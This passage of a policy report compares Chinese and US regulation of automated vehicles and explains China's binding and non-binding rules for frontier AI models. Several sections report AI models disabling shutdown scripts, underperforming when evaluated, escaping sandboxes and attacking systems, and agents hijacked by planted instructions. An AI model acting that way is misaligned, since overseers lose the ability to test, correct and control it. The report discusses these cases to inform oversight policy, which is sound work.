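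The order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. Suppose one company has 60 crashes in 30 million km and another has 10 in 2 million km. The first has the lower crash rate, at two per million km compared with five, but the federal data alone would make it look six times worse.

### Permits in California and Texas

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. It can suspend a permit immediately if it considers the vehicles an unreasonable risk. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a robotaxi company may carry paying passengers. Chinese cities use a similar sequence of permits.

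Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, California police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to instruct its cars. The California DMV's 2025 draft regulations required at least 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) of testing in each phase for ordinary cars. This is less than half of the 200,000 km that Jiangmen requires, though both distances provide similarly weak evidence about serious crashes.

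Texas has far lighter rules. A 2017 law allowed driverless cars on the state's roads if they could obey traffic law, carried insurance and had a recording device. It also barred cities from adding their own rules. A 2025 law introduced a state authorisation for commercial driverless services. Companies obtain it largely by certifying that they meet the conditions, which include that the car can stop safely if the ADS fails. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

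Elsewhere, driverless services may be unable to start. In Washington, D.C., a bill to allow them stalled in committee in November 2026 amid concerns about jobs and safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

### The Cruise crash

The best-known American case shows how these powers work together. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

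| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise stops driverless operations across the country |
| 7 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall of 950 vehicles |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA announces a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

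The remedy was a software update that made the car stay where it was after such a crash. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

The DMV acted first because it had a permit to suspend. Its order applied only in California, so Cruise could legally have continued in other states. The DMV also published its reasons and took no action against Cruise's competitors. After the Wuhan stoppage, China reportedly stopped issuing permits to any company, without publishing an order.

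Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. A reporting system that relies on companies' own accounts needs penalties that deter omissions, and the $1.5 million penalty was small for a company owned by General Motors.

The crash also complicates the Chinese requirement to pull over. Moving out of traffic is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but not when a person is under the car. Requiring cars to stay still after every collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave cars blocking the road after minor ones.

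Recalls remain the main federal remedy. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, Claims Journal reported.

### Bills in Congress

Two bills would bring safety cases into federal law. The broader one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would ban the sale of an ADS unless its manufacturer had written a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. By 30 September 2027, NHTSA would have to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the ADS.

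The structure is the same as in the UN and Chinese rules, but instead of needing approval, the manufacturer would certify that its safety case was complete and give it to NHTSA on request. The bill would allow NHTSA to set "objective content requirements" for safety cases. An official can check objectively whether a safety case contains a hazard analysis, but deciding whether the analysis is good takes judgement.

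The bill would also change crash reporting. For about five years, companies would have to report each quarter how far their systems drive, which would make it possible to calculate crash rates. But they would have at least 30 days after a crash to report it, instead of five days after learning of it, and the current order would no longer apply to ADS.

Under the bill, states could not ban the sale of an ADS that had a qualifying safety case, and could not require their own reports of crashes the bill covers. They could enforce rules identical to the federal ones, and injured people could still sue. The bill is controversial partly because it overrides state law. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, after its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

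The second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers lorries and other commercial vehicles. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that a vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. School buses and vehicles carrying certain dangerous goods would need a human operator on board. Remote drivers would have to be in the United States, and the time they spent monitoring a vehicle would count towards their legal limit on driving hours. A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May.

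Neither bill is known to have become law. Either will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

### China and the United States compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The industry ministry must approve each model | No federal approval, but cars that cannot meet a standard need an exemption |
| Proof of safety | From July 2027: inspection of the company and its safety case, plus third-party tests | Manufacturer certifies that the car meets equipment standards; bills would add safety cases |
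| Fallback | From July 2027: Level 3 cars must normally pull over, and Level 4 vehicles must aim for a safe area | No federal standard; California and Texas require driverless cars to be able to reach a safe stop |
| Records | National standard for ADS recorders, in force since January 2026 | No federal requirement for an ADS recorder; California requires sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash |
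| Public crash data | No national database; a reporting platform for regulators is planned | Individual reports, partly redacted and without mileage |
| Responsibility for traffic violations | Usually the owner or user under local rules; the manufacturer or importer under the draft national law | Depends on the state; California's police can send notices to the manufacturer |
| Local variation | Cities run their own trials; the draft law would let approved cars use their ADS nationwide | States set their own conditions for driverless cars |

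### Should the government check before or after sale?

The main argument for China's approach is that the first people exposed to a faulty ADS on the road have not agreed to test it. Safety groups in the United States generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

How much an early check would help depends on the fault. Roadworks are common, so a test with cones and a closed lane might well have revealed Waymo's problem before its cars carried passengers. The Cruise crash was much more unusual, and a standard set of track tests would probably have missed the fault behind it, though a good inspector reading a safety case might have asked what the car does when someone is underneath it.

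National approval also spares companies from having to satisfy 50 states. China does not yet fully have this advantage because its national pilot is limited to selected roads.

The American system brings automated vehicles to market faster. Mercedes-Benz customers in California and Nevada could buy a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams by 2024, while Chinese consumers still cannot buy one. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, delaying their release leads to more deaths. Waymo's own studies report that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. But this argument applies only to systems that are safer than human drivers, and the federal government does not check whether a system is safer before it is sold.

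Objective tests would give American companies more certainty and leave officials less room to favour anyone. For driving competence, however, such tests are still only planned, and NHTSA has not written them.

Public disclosure is the clearest strength of American regulation today. Anyone can read Cruise's recall report, whereas the public still doesn't know what stopped Baidu's cars in Wuhan. This disclosure doesn't depend on self-certification. The United States could inspect safety cases before sale and still publish its crash reports. China could likewise publish redacted crash reports while keeping type approval.

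## What rules does China apply to its most capable AI models?

A company needs clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The binding tests mostly concern what the model writes about politics and society. Official guidance on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control became much more detailed in 2025 and 2026, but companies don't have to follow it.

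### The 2023 measures

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The CAC issued them with six other agencies, including MIIT and the police ministry. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China.

Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the CAC before releasing a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers general-purpose chatbots, because users can ask them about anything, including politics, but probably not an app that only removes the background from photos.

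The measures set no threshold for computing power or dangerous capabilities. A modest chatbot with a million users must therefore go through the check, while a far more capable model that only a company's own engineers use does not.

Providers must also comply with older rules on recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis" (AI-generated media such as deepfakes), and with the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists all of these as in force.

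To file, a provider first assesses its own service or hires an outside body to do so. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for annotating training data. The provincial office runs its own tests and passes the file to the national CAC. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. A company that builds a product on another firm's filed model usually only has to register the product with the provincial office.

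This is legally a filing rather than a licence, but the CAC can demand changes and withhold the filing number indefinitely, so for a company it works much like type approval does for a carmaker.

### What the CAC tests

The test criteria are in a recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, developed the standard from a technical document it published in 2024. The figures below come from the 2024 document.

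Providers have to test for 31 risks, with a minimum number of questions for each:

| Type of risk | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "core socialist values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copying protected work or leaking trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Harm to other people's rights, including health, privacy and reputation | 7 | 140 |
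| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services, such as medical ones | 2 | 40 |

The first two rows are political and social content. They account for 17 of the 31 risks and 850 of the 1,130 minimum questions, or about 75 percent. (The whole question bank must have at least 2,000, so the actual share depends on how a company fills the rest.)

None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability, such as designing a pathogen, breaking into computer networks or evading human control. A question about making a bomb could come up under terrorism or harm to health, but the assessor would check whether the answer was acceptable, not how much the model could help a determined bomb-maker.

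For the assessment, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 15 of 300 harmless questions on subjects such as Chinese history, politics and religion, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

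A 90 percent pass rate may be good enough for tests of politically embarrassing content, but it would be a poor standard for tests of weapons instructions. If a model gives usable instructions for a nerve agent one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting them.

The state also tests models itself. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials from local CAC offices were asking companies' models batches of questions. Many of the questions were about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping.

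The 2024 document also told providers to watch for more severe risks: AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these. In 2025, TC260 turned its drafts into the first national standards on AI security. These still focused on current harms rather than frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI.

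### Labels on AI-generated content

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label what their models generate. The CAC and three other agencies issued the labelling measures, and a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the format.

Suppose someone uses AI to generate a video of a flood in Wuhan. The video must carry a visible notice that AI made it, and the file must contain hidden data identifying the provider. When the user posts the video, the platform has to check for that data and add its own notice. If the data is missing but the platform finds other signs of AI, it marks the video as suspected AI content. A user can ask for a version without the visible notice, but has to accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

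The authorities enforce these rules. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned ByteDance's video editor, Jianying, and its image and video generator, Jimeng AI, for labelling violations in 2026. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also names labelling as a driver of tougher enforcement that year.

Labels on AI-generated content help against fraud and rumours, but they do not stop a model that can attack a power grid. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home can also usually leave them out.

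### One model from training to release

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model that writes software and is very good at finding security flaws. It uses the model internally for three months, launches a chatbot and then publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model.

| Stage | Can the state stop it? |
|---|---|
| Training | It needs no permit under the 2023 measures. The authorities can act if the company used data illegally, and some research needs an ethics review. |
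| Use inside the company | The 2023 measures don't apply. The authorities would have to rely on general laws, such as those on cybersecurity. |
| Assessment and filing | Yes. The CAC can withhold the filing. |
| Listing in an app store | Yes. The store must check the provider's labelling before it lists the app. |
| Publishing the weights | Increasingly. Companies have begun registering open releases, and proposed export controls would add more oversight. |
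| After launch | The authorities can order the company to fix or suspend its own service. They can't recall copies of the weights. |

The ethics review is the only check in the table that could come before training. Under rules in force since December 2023, a company's own committee reviews sensitive research, and outside experts review certain projects again. The list of these projects includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk. A frontier model could well fall into the first group. But the review was designed for research ethics in general, and the list does not include models that could help build weapons.

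### Models that stay inside a company

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A hospital that tests a model with its own staff, for example, does not have to file with a censor. The exemption also covers the country's most capable models during the months when only their developers can use them.

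A model can do serious harm in those months. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* describes reports of models that exploited flaws in their test environment to get better scores, broke out of that environment and intruded into real outside systems. A similar failure could happen before the company had filed anything with the CAC.

Internal use will matter more if AI starts doing much of the work of building its successors. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). No known binding Chinese rule requires a company to tell the government before it starts such a project.

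### Models with published weights

Many of the best Chinese models have open weights. The 2023 measures regulate services, and it isn't clear that publishing weights counts as providing a service. A large developer usually runs a public chatbot too, so it has to file the model anyway. But whoever downloads the weights can change the model after the CAC has tested it.

The American standards agency NIST tested one such model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of comparable American models did. NIST says that users who run an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, however strong.

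In October 2026 China proposed export controls, not yet in force, on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the controls would cover transferring a model or deploying it on servers abroad, but not access through websites, apps and APIs (the interfaces by which other software uses a model). On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

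This gives the state a chance to block a dangerous open release. It is unclear whether the state will use it that way, since export controls can also protect a commercial lead, and nothing published about the registrations mentions a safety test. Concordia AI concluded in October that the controls did not mean that open-weight releases would end.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi called for open source and sharing, but also for security and controllability. Webster infers from the continuing releases of open-weight models that the government had not seen the recent ones as an unacceptable risk.

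### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's framework is China's most detailed official account of what could go wrong with AI. TC260 released the first version in 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the CAC. No version is binding.

Version 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identify three that received much more attention than before:

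- **Weapons.** TC260 warned that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It advised developers to exclude sensitive data in these fields from training.
- **Loss of control.** It called for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" and one-click controls in extreme situations.
- **Open models.** It warned that defects in an open model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. Its only proposed technical remedy was better assessment of how such flaws spread.

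The framework also called for a national system of AI safety assessment but did not create one. It included a risk-grading scheme that other regulators could adapt, based on a system's intelligence, use and scale. Ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scheme into a formal standard.

Version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework replaced version 2.0 on 14 September 2026, according to TMTPost's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further than version 2.0 on loss of control. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, and of models that deliberately did worse when they detected that someone was evaluating them. It says such behaviour challenges the effectiveness of safety testing. It also warns that AI may be starting to improve itself, at a speed and in a direction that humans might not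 foresee or control.

An appendix of about ten pages covers agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks. The risks in the main text include agents with excessive permissions, attackers who hijack an agent's goals, and corrupted memories. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that Chinese researchers have repeatedly observed agents putting the task before safety and disguising misaligned actions as legitimate ones.

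TC260 is blunter about the risks of open and closed models than in the earlier versions. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't repair every copy. Closed models have opaque safeguards that outsiders struggle to audit. The guiding principles give equal weight to development and security but call innovation the "first priority".

Other official bodies have raised similar concerns. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a central government white paper in late 2025 discussed the risk of AI helping people misuse dual-use chemicals, apparently the first to do so explicitly. The same publication notes that in September 2026 the CAC itself drew attention to loss of control and to AI's use in biology.

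### The national emergency plan

In February 2025 China published a revised national emergency plan that mentions AI safety. The plan, which also covers floods, industrial accidents and epidemics, sets out how officials monitor, report and respond to crises.

If an AI agent disrupted hospitals in three provinces, a plan of this kind would help determine who took charge. It does not require developers to test their models, and officials can respond only to incidents they hear about.

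### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance under CAICT, a research academy linked to MIIT. The text closely followed commitments that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that year. Companies renewed the Chinese commitments in July 2025, adding slightly more on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

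Chinese companies rarely publish safety test results for their AI models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The total includes older models from when few developers anywhere published such results, and companies may have run tests without publishing the results. Even so, outsiders usually can't check whether a Chinese developer tested its model for dangerous capabilities.

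Several companies changed their practice in the second half of 2026. In August, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 and restricted the model's most sensitive hacking features to vetted security partners. The company said it had recorded 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

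In December, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the company sets stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax's new M4 model broke modern cryptographic schemes that nobody was known to have broken. It also escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version and offers them only to a few Chinese research institutions.

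MiniMax decided by itself which capabilities were too dangerous to publish. Another company with a similar model could decide differently, and no known rule would require it to follow MiniMax's example.

### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It launched in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

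*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the institute's main job as representing China in discussions abroad and advising the government at home. Unlike the British institute, it shows few signs of testing models itself. AI Frontiers reported that it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own in 2025. It has no known power to demand access to a model or delay a release.

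Some of its members do test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The tests used the British institute's software and covered risks such as strategic deception and help with weapons. Concordia AI also runs its own monitoring platform. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

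Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions. CnAISDA still gives scientists who worry about catastrophic risks a recognised platform and better access to officials. If the government decides to write binding rules, that platform and access could matter more than CnAISDA's formal powers.

### Laws and standards in 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, as Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* explains. For the first time, the law has a clause dedicated to AI safety. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but creates no new binding duties for developers.

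The new binding AI rules of 2026 address more familiar harms. On 10 April the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on humanlike AI services such as AI companions, including a ban on virtual partners for minors. Draft rules from the same month cover privacy, likeness and labelling for digital avatars, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

China is still some way from having a general AI law. In March, the legislature promised more research on one, and several groups of scholars have published drafts. One group, at Nanjing University, wants a short law that sets out principles and leaves the details to later regulations. In early November, officials said they were preparing legislation on AI applications, data, computing power and algorithms, along with safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning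 development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable for the legislation or the standards. If the standards cover development, they could apply to models that a company has not released.

The authorities are also building a safety benchmark for large models. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the concerns behind it include data leaks and hallucinations.

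| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI services | Binding; in force since 15 August 2023 |
| Labelling measures and GB 45438-2025 | Binding; in force since 1 September 2025 |
| GB/T 45654-2025 on the security of generative AI services | Recommended, but used for filing; in force since 1 November 2025 |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding; in force since 1 January 2026, with no new duties for developers in its AI clause |
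| Measures on humanlike AI services | Binding; in force since 15 July 2026 |
| Measures on digital avatars | Published as a draft; comments closed on 6 May 2026 |
| Export controls on 23 AI-related technologies | Proposed in October 2026 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, including its guidance on agents | Non-binding; published in September 2026 |
| Safety benchmark for large models | In development in July 2026 |
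| General AI law, and safety standards from development to deployment | Planned; no timetable |

A September 2026 opinion from the Supreme People's Court lets victims claim against the provider of a software model only if the provider was at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*.

### What China says in international talks

China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced regular meetings on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xi said AI must stay under human control. But neither government agreed to slow development, and China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" (SCSP, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

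The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's short record of the meeting has little detail. A few days earlier, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that conflicts with human expectations in its goals and threatens human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing AI development. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

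China also promotes a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed in July to establish. None of these statements or agreements is known to require a Chinese developer to do anything.

### Is China serious about severe risks?

There is a good case that China has made a serious start. In two years, TC260 went from a first outline of AI risks to describing models that resist shutdown and deceive their evaluators. Its documents often lead to rules, as they did for labelling, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States. The state can also already stop a public launch. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point in its title, where "Mythos" refers to an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills.

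Sceptics can point to what the state enforces. Sheehan and Singer wrote that control over politically sensitive content had been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and they did not expect that to change. The CAC has sanctioned apps over missing labels, but it is not known to have blocked a model because the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that was in no hurry to write new binding rules and used TC260's frameworks to keep its influence.

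According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese experts reject this criticism and argue that China already has a fairly comprehensive system while the United States lacks even a basic federal one. They are right that China's government has more power over public AI services. But a fairly comprehensive system can leave out the worst risks. A company could follow every rule on content, labels and personal data and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

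The sceptics describe the law in force more accurately. The evidence for a serious start is mostly from 2026 and consists mainly of documents, plans and companies' own decisions. That evidence is still worth taking seriously, because officials who cared only about censorship would have had little reason to describe models that disable shutdown scripts in such detail.

The CAC could show that it takes severe risks seriously without waiting for an AI law. Article 17 already requires a security assessment, so TC260 could add tests of whether a model helps with weapons and cyberattacks to its standard, and the CAC could reject filings without them. Covering models that a company uses only internally would be harder, because the 2023 measures expressly exempt them.

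## Which features of the vehicle rules appear in China's AI model rules?

China's rules for AI models include one of seven main features of the vehicle rules, partly include four others and lack the remaining two. The closest matches are in the rules on what a model writes. Companies have far fewer duties to prevent a model from helping someone build a weapon or from escaping its developer's control.

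A feature counts as present only if companies must comply with it, either by law or to get a filing through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). "Partly present" means the binding AI rule is narrower than the vehicle rule. Non-binding guidance doesn't affect the verdicts, though it shows what officials are considering. Some of the vehicle features are not yet in force. GB 44721-2026 takes effect in July 2027, and the manufacturer's responsibility for traffic violations is only in a draft law.

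### Guidance that becomes mandatory

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed that automated cars detect their own failures years before it could require this of every manufacturer. Its draft guide on approving such cars, *智能网联汽车生产企业及产品准入管理指南（试行）（征求意见稿）* (2021), included this duty, along with detecting whether the car was still within its design operating conditions. A recommended standard followed in 2024 and the mandatory one in 2026. Cybersecurity requirements also moved from recommended to mandatory. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes the recommended GB/T 40861-2021 as the technical basis for the mandatory GB 44495-2024.

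Like the vehicle rules, China's AI model rules on labelling began as non-binding guidance and later became mandatory. The standards committee TC260 published a guide to labelling AI-generated content in August 2023, and the mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect two years later.

Sheehan and Singer also connect the labelling standards to TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, because four months after releasing the framework, TC260 published a plan of the standards needed to implement it. But the CAC published its draft labelling measures in September 2024, the same month as the framework, so the framework probably described a rule that was already being drafted.

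The equivalent for dangerous capabilities would be a GB standard based on TC260's advice about weapons and loss of control, with tests that a model could fail. No such standard exists yet. Even a recommended standard would have some effect because, as Wang and colleagues note, companies that follow one can gain a presumption of compliance or favourable evidence in court.

### Local trials before national rules

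This feature is absent from the AI model rules. The 2023 measures on generative AI applied nationwide from the start, and provincial CAC offices handle filings under national rules. Shanghai and several provinces have passed their own AI regulations, but Wang and colleagues found in late 2024 that these mostly repeated existing provisions and promoted local industry, without adding new legal norms.

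A city can try out rules for cars because the cars stay on its roads. A chatbot's users may be anywhere, so a trial would have to limit the users or the tasks instead. For example, a regulator could let 500 vetted engineers use a new coding model for three months, receive a report of every security incident, and then decide whether to allow wider access. Z.ai and MiniMax have similarly offered their models' most sensitive abilities only to selected partners, but the companies chose to do so themselves, and no regulator is known to have used the results to write rules.

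China does run trials for some software. Wang and colleagues treat financial AI, along with automated driving, as a case in which pilot projects led to national standards. Like a robotaxi, a bank's lending model has a licensed operator and a defined task, so regulators know whom to supervise and what to measure.

### Approval before release

A company cannot launch a public chatbot until the CAC accepts its filing under Article 17 of the 2023 measures. The AI model rules therefore partly require approval before release. The CAC checks content but does not check for dangerous capabilities.

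China already has a content check, in which testers use the criteria in GB/T 45654-2025 to decide whether a model's answers are acceptable.

No binding Chinese rule requires a check on an AI model's dangerous capabilities. In such a check, testers measure how much the model could help someone determined to misuse it, or what it could do on its own. They remove or bypass its safeguards, give it tools and try to get its best performance. For example, they might give two groups of novices a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills as making a pathogen, and let only one group use the model. If 10 percent succeed without the model and 30 percent with it, the model helps substantially.

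The same model can do well on one check and badly on the other. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents can pass the content check, even if it knows a great deal about making them and a few hours of retraining would remove the refusals. A small model that knows almost no chemistry could fail it by giving unacceptable answers about Chinese history.

A good approval process would first measure the capability. If the model proved dangerous, testers would then measure how well its safeguards withstand attack. Even good safeguards should count for little in a model with open weights, because users can remove them.

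Approval rules also have to cover changes to a product. Extending a car's ADS from motorways to city streets would probably require a new approval under GB 44721-2026. For a model, the nearest equivalent is access to new tools, because a model that can run code and make payments can do much more damage than one that only answers questions. But a company that builds a product on another firm's filed model usually only has to register the product.

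In January, TC260 suggested a stricter approach in *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), its draft of a non-binding general guide to the safe use of AI. Under the draft, a company should repeat its safety tests if an application's use, intelligence or scale changes significantly, and return to the planning stage if the safeguards no longer work.

### A safety case and an audit of the company

Both features are absent from China's binding rules for AI models. A company that files a chatbot does not have to explain which severe harms the model could cause, why its safeguards are sufficient or which risks remain. The filing process also doesn't include an inspection of how the company manages safety.

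A safety case for a model could use the same structure as one for a robotaxi. This extract is invented:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot does not give people without laboratory training substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. |
| Argument | The model knows enough to help, so safety depends on its safeguards. A filter blocks dangerous requests, staff review accounts that repeatedly trigger it, and the company protects the weights from theft. |
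| Evidence | Fifty specialists spent four weeks trying to get past the filter; novices attempted a harmless laboratory task with and without the chatbot; outside experts tried to steal the weights. |
| Remaining risk | Someone may find a new way past the filter. The company undertakes to switch off detailed biology answers within an hour of discovering one. |

Inspectors would find this harder to judge than a safety case for night driving. Unlike pedestrians around a car, people who want to misuse a model study its safeguards and share the methods that work. The failure of fifty specialists to get past those safeguards in four weeks is therefore limited evidence of what thousands of users will manage in a year.

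Inspectors auditing an AI company might ask who can delay a launch, whether the safety testers report to the manager in charge of it, and how many employees can copy the model's weights.

TC260's draft guide includes something similar. A company would rate the risk of an AI application on a five-grade scale, and rate the safety maturity of every organisation that builds or runs it. No organisation's maturity grade could be lower than the application's risk grade. If a hospital planned to use a diagnostic tool with a risk grade of four, a supplier with a maturity grade of three would have to improve, or the hospital would have to replace that supplier. This rule would be useful for hospitals and banks, but it covers applications of AI and doesn't require a regulator to inspect the developer of a frontier model.

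### Event records open to the authorities

China's AI model rules partly cover event records. If a provider finds that someone is using its service for illegal activity, Article 14 of the 2023 measures requires it to keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. Under Article 19, providers must cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months. None of these rules lists what an AI agent must record, whereas GB 44497-2024 does so for an ADS.

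Such a list could follow the vehicle recorder quite closely:

| Vehicle recorder | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| The ADS starts or stops driving | The agent starts or stops a task |
| Takeover request | The agent's request for approval, and the person's answer |
| Steering and braking commands | Commands to other software, such as payments, emails and file deletions |
| Objects detected around the car | Files, messages and web pages that the agent read |
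| Software version | Model version, instructions and permissions |

Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer database. These records would show whether the agent had permission, whether an employee approved the deletion, and whether the agent had just read a web page containing an attacker's instructions. They might not show why the model followed those instructions.

A car needs to save only the seconds around a crash because the crash is usually obvious. Damage by an AI agent may come to light much later. If an agent inserts a security flaw into a bank's software and nobody notices for a year, six months of logs won't go back far enough. Keeping logs for longer would threaten privacy more, though, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can also turn off the logging.

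TC260's draft guide recommends keeping records of important decisions, such as which model and data sources to use. After a major incident, these records, unlike a vehicle's recorder, could show which manager accepted a risk.

### A required safe fallback

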